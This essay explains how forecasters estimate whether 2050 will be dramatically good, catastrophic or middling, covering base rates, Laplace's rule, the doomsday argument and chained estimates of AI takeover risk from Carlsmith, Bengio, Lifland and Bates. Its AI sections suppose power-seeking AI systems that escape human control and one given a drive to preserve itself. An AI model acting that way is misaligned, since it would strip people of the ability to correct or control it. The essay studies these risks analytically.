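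None of these types is defined as good. Baum and colleagues note that a technological breakthrough could lead to catastrophe as easily as to expansion into space, so one future can belong to two types. Someone who gives a 60% chance of technological transformation has therefore not estimated the chance that life will be better.

A forecaster has to decide what makes one world better than another. Baum and colleagues note that some ethical theories add up everyone's quality of life, others take the average, and others give priority to the worst off. A future with great average wealth and a miserable minority could rate well under a theory that takes the average but badly under one that prioritizes the worst off. Counting animals also changes how we judge the present. People slaughtered about 68 billion farmed animals in 2012, many of them after lives of suffering, so on some views the world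 may already contain more bad than good.

Forethought's split between the chance of survival and the value of the future comes from *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by the philosopher William MacAskill, who calls the two parts Surviving and Flourishing. He measures Flourishing against the "best feasible future", one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. A "mostly-great" future is at least half as valuable as that one, and a "eutopia" is at least 90% as valuable.

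By MacAskill's measure, a future can be wonderful to live in and still be a failure. Suppose that by 2050 nobody is poor, diseases are rare and most people live happily to 120, but decisions made by then permanently limit civilisation to 5% of the value it could have had. This future would be dramatically good compared with today. Yet because the lost value could never be recovered, it may even count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

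MacAskill says his own views are close to the figures in his example, which are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, the average value of surviving futures. On those figures, raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse compare the best futures to an island. A crew could reach it because it is large, because they navigate well, or because a few of them know the way and strike a deal with the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the island is small and that people probably won't steer towards it.

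Several groups would dispute this:

- People who hold the view that Forethought calls "easy eutopia" think the island is large, so that most societies that survive and prosper would come close to the best.
- Some people think value levels off. Once everyone is living well, they see little to gain from filling more planets with equally happy people, so a paradise on Earth might already score 90%.
- Some ethical theories count only people who already exist. For them, an empty galaxy is no loss.
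- People who give priority to preventing suffering may see a vast future population mainly as a danger.

The disagreement is largely about values, so better forecasting can't settle it. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that it may be hard to do much about Flourishing. He also admits that such abstract reasoning could lead people astray.

MacAskill's idea of "viatopia" may be more useful for judging 2050. It describes a society that can still steer towards the best futures because existential risk is low, many moral views flourish and people make big decisions thoughtfully. A modestly prosperous world in 2050 could meet that description, but a richer one would not if it had permanently fixed its course.

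### Where the middling band ends

The middling category covers every outcome that fits neither extreme, so small changes to the definitions of the extremes can move a lot of probability into or out of it. Suppose "dramatically good" meant only that the average person's income had doubled by 2050. Steady growth of 3% a year would achieve that in 24 years. If it meant a tenfold rise, growth would have to average about 10% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. A forecast of 3% growth would therefore count as dramatically good under the first definition and middling under the second.

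Baum and colleagues find the boundary of the status quo similarly unclear. The status quo could mean that the world stays as it is, that it keeps changing at the same rate, or that its rate of change keeps rising as it has before. If current trends continue, advances in computing could lead to transformative AI, and environmental damage could lead to disaster. A forecaster who expects "more of the same" could therefore be predicting an outcome in any of the three bands.

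Finer categories help separate a mildly disappointing future from a mildly pleasant one. Surveys of AI researchers often use five, from extremely good to extremely bad.

### By what date

Many widely quoted estimates don't use 2050 as a cutoff, and some are repeated without their dates. Axios reported Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction without a date, while The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gave it as the chance within the next thirty years. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us.

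Converting a risk estimate from one period to another requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, which leaves a 5/6 chance of avoiding it. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the 24 years to 2050 is (5/6)^(24/100), or about 95.7%, so the risk by 2050 is about 4.3%.

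Ord attributed more than half of the total to AI, though, so the risk probably isn't spread evenly over the century. If the one-in-six risk is spread evenly over the first fifty years alone, the power becomes 24/50 and the risk by 2050 rises to about 8.4%. If all of it falls before 2050, the risk by then is 16.7%. If powerful AI accounts for all the risk and arrives only after 2050, the risk by 2050 is close to zero. Ord's estimate for the century is compatible with any of these figures.

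The same calculation turns Hinton's 10–20% over thirty years into roughly 8–16% over 24 years. Christiano's 2023 figures can't be converted this way because they cover the ten years after powerful AI arrives. That period would end in 2040 if it arrives in 2030, but in 2055 if it arrives in 2045.

A forecaster also has to say whether a catastrophe's cause or its damage must come before the deadline. If AI gained irreversible control in 2048 but people's lives kept improving until 2055, someone assessing the world in 2050 would see only the improvement.

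### On what condition

Forecasts also depend on what people do about the risk. Christiano's 2023 figures allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. He raised the chance that AI systems built by humans take over from 15% to about 50% when asked what would happen without those efforts. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. But he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent assumption, since a company that fixes its product so that customers will buy it is already making some effort.

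Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That is about the same as his earlier 50%, which also assumed little or no caution. Comparing it with his 22% from 2023 is less fair and would make his estimate seem to have more than doubled.

He has become more worried in other ways, now calling the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies and expecting it much sooner. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as seeing "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly more if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development.

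The most common condition placed on these estimates is that the technology arrives. An unconditional estimate also has to include futures in which it doesn't, which could also be good or bad.

Take a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2050. If it arrives, she expects a dramatically good world with 35% probability, a catastrophic one with 15% and a middling one with 50%. If it doesn't, she expects 2%, 2% and 96%. These are invented numbers, chosen to show the method:

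| | Dramatically good | Catastrophic | Middling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives (60%) | 0.6 × 35 = 21.0% | 0.6 × 15 = 9.0% | 0.6 × 50 = 30.0% |
| AI doesn't arrive (40%) | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8% | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8% | 0.4 × 96 = 38.4% |
| Overall | 21.8% | 9.8% | 68.4% |

If a forecaster tells one reporter that the risk of catastrophe is 15% and another that it is 9.8%, she hasn't changed her mind. The same method works for longer chains of conditions.

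The 60% needs a definition too. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. But the post gives only an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. Someone who means "the technology exists" can therefore give a much higher probability for 2050 than someone who means "it has changed how people live". The 35% and 15% have to fit whichever meaning she chooses and allow for the chance that AI arrives in 2048 and has had little time to do good or harm.

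If our forecaster raises the chance of arrival to 90% and changes nothing else, her overall figures become 31.7% dramatically good, 13.7% catastrophic and 54.6% middling. She now gives both a dramatically good and a catastrophic future a higher chance, although her view of what AI would do to the world is the same.

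## Looking for a base rate

The last example used invented percentages. A forecaster who wants better ones usually starts with comparable past cases. To predict how long a new railway line will take to build, an engineer can add up the times for each stage in the plan, or look up how long similar lines took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky favoured the second method, which forecasters now call reference class forecasting. They had found that people who reason from the details of their own plans tend to underestimate costs, delays and risks.

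A base rate depends on which cases are counted as similar, and *Multitudinous outside views* points out that this choice is subjective. Most sensible choices probably lead to similar answers for railways, but the answers for the world in 2050 can differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Humanity's survival so far

*Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this fact to limit the plausible risk of extinction from natural causes in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They assume the same risk, μ, in every year, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving this long, which all but rules out anything higher. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 10%, so a somewhat higher risk is unlikely but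 possible. Starting the count two million years ago, with the first members of the genus *Homo*, lowers the 10% bound to 1 in 870,000 a year.

Over the 24 years to 2050, these upper bounds come to about 0.17%, 0.028% and 0.003%, and the true risk could be far lower. Other evidence is consistent with them. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in that record. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may come as often as every 17,000 years, but people survived the worst one of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia.

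The bounds cover only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. For almost all of those 200,000 years nobody had nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, so humanity's survival over that time is no evidence of how dangerous such things are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that a new risk could easily exceed the old ones. They take Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of nuclear war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would wipe out humanity. The risk of extinction that year would then have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest upper bound.

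Other animals have already been through such a change. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* covers 29,400 vertebrate species. At the natural rate of the past two million years, about 9 of them would die out between 1900 and 2050. About 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900. A forecast made from fossils in 1900 would have been too low by a factor of about 60, because the fossils came from a world without industry. People are harder to wipe out than most vertebrates, since they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. But several other human species have died out, and our ancestors probably caused some of those extinctions.

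### Whether survivors can trust the record

Bostrom's point that observers always find themselves on an Earth-like planet where life survived raises a doubt about all such records. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom applied this point to cosmic disasters. They argued that if intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's long survival can't rule out that something sterilises a typical cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years.

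*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have killed everyone. Suppose each period of history has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and humanity survives an eruption only 10% of the time. Out of 100 periods, 50 pass without an eruption and 5 have an eruption that people survive. Survivors therefore see eruptions in 5 periods out of 55, or 1 in 11, while the true rate of 1 in 2 is 5.5 times as high.

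The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and that this cancels the bias. A record of 22 periods with two eruptions, both survived, is about 5,000 times more likely if the true rate is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2. Humanity's chance of surviving the two eruptions is 1% in either case, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Survivors who see an eruption in 1 period out of 11 should therefore conclude that the rate is about 1 in 11. Thomas adds that a Martian who had watched the Earth from safety would have the same evidence and should reach the same conclusion.

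His arithmetic looks right. He concedes that one of his premises is controversial, because philosophers disagree about whether people should count their own existence as evidence. But this dispute makes little difference to estimates of natural risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the bias and found that it would at most double their upper limits on the risk if the step to a species capable of science was a single chance event. The record becomes useless only if that step needed a nearly fixed wait of about 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before most other people.

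### Nuclear near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been close calls besides the Cuban crisis. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

To get a base rate from close calls, a forecaster has to know how close they were. Suppose there have been three since 1945, a number chosen only for illustration. If each had a 10% chance of turning into nuclear war, the world had a 73% chance of getting through all of them. If each had a one in three chance, the world had a 30% chance. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the 10% figure by only about 2.5 to 1, which is weak evidence.

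If crises keep coming at the same pace, the 10% figure implies about an 8.5% chance of nuclear war by 2050, and the one in three figure implies about 26%. Such a war might or might not kill a large share of humanity. A more hopeful reading of near misses is that the safeguards worked, though in 1983 the safeguard was one man's judgment.

### Laplace's rule of succession

When an event has never happened, dividing the number of cases by the number of years gives a probability of zero, which is too confident. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoided this by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start, then applying Bayes' theorem after each year without the event. After n such years, his rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the event happens in the next year. By the same rule, someone who had seen eight sunrises and knew nothing else about the sun would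 give a 1 in 10 chance that it fails to rise tomorrow.

For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies the chances of getting through each year. Every further quiet year lowers the risk slightly, so the chance that nothing happens in the next m years is:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

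For 2050, m is 24. Counting from 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons, gives 81 years without a man-made catastrophe on a global scale, and a chance of 24/106, or 22.6%. Counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens* gives 200,000 years without extinction, and a chance of 24/200,025, or 0.012%. The first estimate is nearly 1,900 times the second because of the choice of starting point. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and there is no formula for choosing the right one.

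For dangers that technology has created, 1945 seems the better starting point. But someone worried about AI could just as well start with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. With only four years since then, all without a catastrophe, the estimated chance of one by mid-century is 24/29, or 83%.

That absurdly high figure comes from the rule's main fault, which *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains. With no quiet years on record, the rule gives any event a 50% chance of happening in the first year. In 2003 it would have given the Gherkin, a London office tower finished that year, a 50% chance of collapsing within twelve months. The essay's remedy is to choose a sensible first-year chance based on other evidence, which amounts to adding imaginary quiet years to the record. A 2% first-year chance of nuclear catastrophe adds 48 years and lowers the 22.6% to 15.6%. A 0.1% chance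 lowers it to 2.2%, so the result depends more on the forecaster's judgment about the first year than on the 81 years of evidence.

Laplace's rule also ignores what the event is. No golden age has arrived since 1945 either, so the rule gives it the same 22.6% chance by 2050. A forecaster who applied the rule to five unprecedented futures, only one of which could happen, would give them a combined chance of 113%.

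The answer from Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the other counts ten separate years and gives 48%. Sevilla and Erdil propose t/(T + t) instead, where T is the length of the quiet period and t the length of the forecast. This formula gives the same answer in any unit. For a quiet period of 81 years it gives 22.9%, so the correction hardly matters here. They warn that it overestimates in the same situations as the original rule.

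Their method is more useful for disasters that have happened before. If S events have occurred in T years, counting from the first, the chance of no more in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S). Sevilla and Erdil mention three pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population, starting with the Antonine Plague in the second century. That gives about a 3.8% chance of another by 2050, or about 5% if the 1918 flu also passed the threshold. Unlike most estimates in this field, these are based on past events. But many definitions of catastrophe require more than 3% of humanity to die, and vaccines and air travel have changed the risk since Roman times.

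Years may also be the wrong thing to count. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to an image of Bostrom's, in which people invent things by drawing balls from an urn and a black ball means extinction. The post estimates the chance of a black ball in the next century in four ways:

| What counts as a draw | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| Each year since farming began | 1% |
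| Each year of the last 250 | 28% |
| Each year of life lived by one person since 1750 | 62% |
| Each billion dollars of output since 1750 | 90% |

The higher figures reflect how much more people will invent in the coming century if invention keeps pace with population or wealth. The post's author doubts that the model is realistic, and a reader objected that the urn may contain no black balls. Laplace's rule excludes that possibility because it implies that any event will eventually happen.

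### Earlier jumps in growth

The usual precedents for a dramatically good outcome are the farming revolution, which began about 12,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution, which began about 250 years ago. By rough reconstructions, the world economy took about a thousand years to double in farming times, and it now doubles every 20 to 25 years. If growth sped up by the same factor again, the economy would double about every six months.

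Two jumps are too few for a good base rate. With farming as the first event, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives about a 0.4% chance of another jump by 2050. Counting output instead of years would raise that chance greatly, as it does with the urn, because the world now produces more in a year than it did in whole centuries of the farming era.

Neither jump made life far better for most people within 24 years. The skeletons of early farmers suggest that many were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them. In Britain, ordinary workers' wages grew more slowly than output for decades after factories arrived. People gained enormously from industry, but it took generations. A closer precedent for a good outcome by 2050 may be the 25 years after 1950, when world life expectancy rose by more than ten years. Whether a repeat of that would be dramatically good or only middling depends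 on where the threshold for dramatically good is set.

### Predictions of utopia and doom that failed

Sceptics often use past predictions as the reference class instead. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the Second Coming on 22 October 1844. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Optimists have made similar mistakes. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

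These failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that give a date. If people announce doom about equally often whether or not it is coming, neither a new announcement nor the failure of an old one is much evidence about whether it is coming. Miller took his date from the Bible, so his mistake has no bearing on nuclear weapons or AI.

The record of doom predictions is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Failed predictions of utopia are fairer evidence, because people would have been around to record a success. Some hopeful predictions did come true. Edward Jenner predicted in 1801 that vaccination would wipe out smallpox, and by 1980 it had. Measuring how often forecasters are right requires a full list of forecasts, not just the ones that became famous because they failed.

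One well-known "doomsday" prediction was partly a success. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to about 25 estimates of the world's population since the birth of Jesus. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. They didn't mean this literally, and the curve implied that the old pattern of growth would have to end. Population growth followed the curve until about 1973 and then slowed. So a trend can fit nearly two thousand years of data and still fail within a generation.

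### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument of Carter and Leslie doesn't rely on data about past extinctions, because it treats a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 100 billion or 10 trillion, and we start by giving each even odds. By Leslie's figure, about 60 billion people were born before today's population. A randomly drawn person is 100 times more likely to be roughly the 60 billionth if the total is 100 billion than if it is 10 trillion. The odds in favor of the smaller total therefore rise to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

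The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used time instead of births. If people today are observing humanity at a random moment in its history, there is a 95% chance that this moment falls in the middle 95% of that history. In that case, humanity's future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, that is between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. Gott's reasoning gives the same formula as Sevilla and Erdil's, t/(T + t), so the chance of extinction by 2050 is again 0.012%.

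Counting births gives a much higher estimate. About 130 million babies are born each year, so some 3 billion more people will be born by 2050. That is roughly 5% of the 63 billion who will have lived by then, which puts the chance that humanity ends by 2050 at about 5%. The argument doesn't establish whether to count years or births.

The physicist Carlton Caves objected that Gott's rule ignores what people already know. Someone who applied the rule to a woman on her fiftieth birthday would be 95% confident that she has between about 1.3 and 1,950 years left, whereas anyone else would use what they know about human lifespans.

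The most common reply, according to *The Noonday Argument* (2021), is the self-indication assumption. On this view, people should treat their own existence as evidence that the total number of people who will ever live is large, since a larger total gives each possible person a better chance of being born. In the example, a person is 100 times more likely to exist if the total is 10 trillion than if it is 100 billion. This exactly cancels the hundredfold shift towards the smaller total, so the odds return to even. Ken Olum defends this reply in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

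Bostrom thinks the assumption justifies too much confidence. Suppose physicists can't decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepted the assumption could tell them that the theory with more observers is almost certainly true and that they don't need an experiment to decide. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, also finds the arguments for the assumption either flawed or inconclusive. But *The Noonday Argument* raises the same objection to the doomsday argument, which reaches near-certainty about a distant future that nobody has observed.

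*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of the doomsday argument that is meant to hold even under the self-indication assumption, and concludes that the risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2% a year. A risk of 0.2% a year comes to about 4.7% by 2050, close to the figure from counting births. Even if the argument is sound, it gives no information about what the catastrophe would be, so the estimate is at most a starting point to revise with evidence about particular dangers.

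### Comparable cases for AI

Tom Davidson has used a more general form of Laplace's rule to estimate when AGI will arrive, and Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains his method. He treats each year of research so far as a failed attempt, and sets the chance of success in the first year by comparison with other cases. He also tries measuring attempts in researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years. In 2021 his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, though other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. The method deliberately ignores how capable AI systems have become, an omission that matters far more now than in 2021.

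Finding precedents for what AI would do after it arrived is harder. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several anyway, using kinds of events that might plausibly include an AI takeover. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. His estimates of the chance that AGI gains control of the resources people now hold were much higher, from 5% to 60%.

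Freitas-Groff offers these as provisional estimates and encourages readers to adjust them. The highest figure for extinction is nearly 1,700 times the lowest. To narrow that range, a forecaster has to work out the steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe and estimate how likely each one is.

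## Building the number from a chain of steps

The probability of a whole sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, provided each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The commuter used a two-step version of this rule for her late train and missed meeting. The rule is exact, so errors come from putting in wrong numbers or leaving out routes to the outcome.

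### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain for AI is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over people in ways nobody intended. These systems would beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

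| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
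| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless the systems hid them. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the end of human control.

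The 5% accounts for the 35% chance that nobody can build such systems in time. Assuming they can be built in time, the same figures give 5.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.9%. The chance by 2050 must be lower than the chance by 2070, but the report doesn't say by how much.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. In it, he gives no reasons and doesn't specify which premises' probabilities had changed. Fairly modest changes would be enough. For instance, raising the third premise to 60% and the fifth to 55% gives 10.6%.

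He had never treated the 5% as firm. When he used low and high guesses for every premise, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also said that most of the people he discussed the subject with, including his friends, were heavily selected for being worried about it.

### Bengio's 20%

In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who developed modern AI, told an Australian radio programme that he put the chance of a catastrophe at around 20%. *P(Doom)* quotes an account that mentions two inputs: a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI or people then turn those abilities against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, which is higher than his estimate. But Bengio also thought there was "maybe"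 a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. Including that step gives 20% if the second input is 80% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2), but only about 12.5% if it is just over 50%.

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposed a more careful version and invited experts to fill in their own numbers. It has four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
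- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

B and C are alternative routes to the same danger, so the formula finds the chance that neither happens and subtracts it from 1:

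Risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

If A, C and D are each 50% and B is 60% (figures chosen only to show the working), the bracket is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the risk is again 20%.

Bengio's estimate covers a broader question than Carlsmith's. Bengio includes people who misuse AI on purpose, and he counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic. His formula also assumes that governments make no relevant changes to regulation. We should therefore expect his number to be higher than Carlsmith's, even if they agreed about everything else.

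### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks AI will very probably kill everyone, rejects this way of estimating. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his case, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as the main example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 75%.

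Silver may have been right to think Trump's chances were poor in August. On this account, his error was to judge the last two stages by his view of the race at that time. If Trump had already got through the first four stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver believed.

An invented example shows how large this error can get. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. But the true probability is half of 0.9⁶ plus a negligible amount, or about 26.6%. Someone who conditioned properly would use 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and about 89% for the third, because each step that happens is more evidence that AI is hard to control.

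Yudkowsky also thinks people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. If they never give any step more than 80%, the whole chain gets at most 26% with six steps, 7% with twelve and 1% with twenty. A sceptic can therefore lower the answer by splitting the same story into more steps.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of his chances of being frozen and later revived "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, but wrote that his own figures had been conditional and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He pointed to businesses that estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, which he thought works much better than guessing the total. Those businesses can measure their rates, though, and can find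 out within weeks if the total was wrong.

For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain, and separately for the probability of the final catastrophe, assuming that AGI is invented. The average direct answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question therefore lowered the answer by a fifth to a quarter, far less than the collapse towards zero that Yudkowsky warns about. But the same people answered both kinds of question, so some of them probably made their answers agree.

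Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem by rewriting his argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

Some forecasters split questions for the opposite reason. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* wrote that people tend to overrate the chance of something dramatic in geopolitics, and that asking how an altercation between two countries would become a war usually lowers their estimate. The longest chain this commenter could remember using had four steps.

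### Routes that the chain leaves out

If a catastrophe can happen without every premise being true, the product is too low even when each figure in it is right. Carlsmith says his 5% is a lower bound for this reason. Someone might release a power-seeking system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. He added a percentage point or two for such cases. In the debate over his draft, he said he didn't think they made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, twice the product. He left out deliberate misuse of AI, which would add to the total.

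In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that the framing of Carlsmith's premises makes readers too hopeful. It leads them to ask how likely a particular AI system is to take over, when safety requires that nobody ever deploys one that does. The difference matters when there are many developers. For example, if twenty each have an independent 98% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all twenty avoid it is only 67%.

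Lifland's figures for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%. His 30% is nearly six times Carlsmith's 5%, although the two agree on the first and last premises. Most of the gap comes from the third premise, on how hard it is to build safe systems, and the fifth, on whether people could still recover. Lifland's figures for those two are each about twice Carlsmith's, and together they account for a factor of 3.75.

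This is a good argument for writing the steps down. When Carlsmith posted the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* in April 2021, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that 5% meant being 95% sure that no such disaster would happen, which he thought was far too confident. Carlsmith answered that the disagreement would be more productive if critics said which premises they would change, or which omitted routes to disaster they considered likely. Critics can do that with Lifland's figures, but not with two numbers given without the steps.

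### How far ten points move the total

Hardly anyone can tell whether to give a premise like Carlsmith's a probability of 40% or 50%. The table shows how his 5.1% total changes when one premise changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Premise | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Strong incentives (80%) | 4.5% | 5.8% |
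| Safe systems are much harder to build (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Permanent loss of human power (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Existential catastrophe (95%) | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| All six together | 1.6% | 12.7% |

A ten-point change matters most for the least likely premises, because ten points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%. No single change affects the total much. But a slightly more pessimistic person would probably raise all six, and a slightly more optimistic person would lower them. The first person's total would then be nearly eight times the second's, even if neither gave an estimate for any one step that sounded extreme.

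### The average and the typical case

Bates went further and argued that multiplying the average answers hides the shape of the uncertainty. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picks one survey answer at random for each step, then multiplies the answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times.

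About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, an average that gives great weight to very small values, was 1.6%. Results can be this low because one low answer sharply reduces the total, and later steps can't raise it again. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a final step at 100% leaves the total at 1.3%. Bates concluded that the world probably has a low risk of this kind of catastrophe, with a small chance that the risk is very high.

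For most decisions, the right number is the ordinary average, not the 1.6%. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 80%. The geometric mean is 1.5%. But out of 1,000 such situations, 900 would produce 9 catastrophes and the other 100 would produce 80, for a total of 89, or 8.9%. Someone deciding today whether to pay for protection, or what odds to accept on a bet, should therefore use 8.9%. Bengio likewise recommends averaging the product of his formula over the uncertain inputs. In Bates's simulation, the ordinary average stays close to the original 18.7% because the computer drew each step independently.

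The typical value becomes useful when people can learn more before they commit themselves. In the example, research showing which situation they were in would keep them from doing too much about a 1% risk or too little about an 80% one. Bates's main practical advice is to plan separately for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and to spend more on finding out which one is real. On his figures, the most informative question is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

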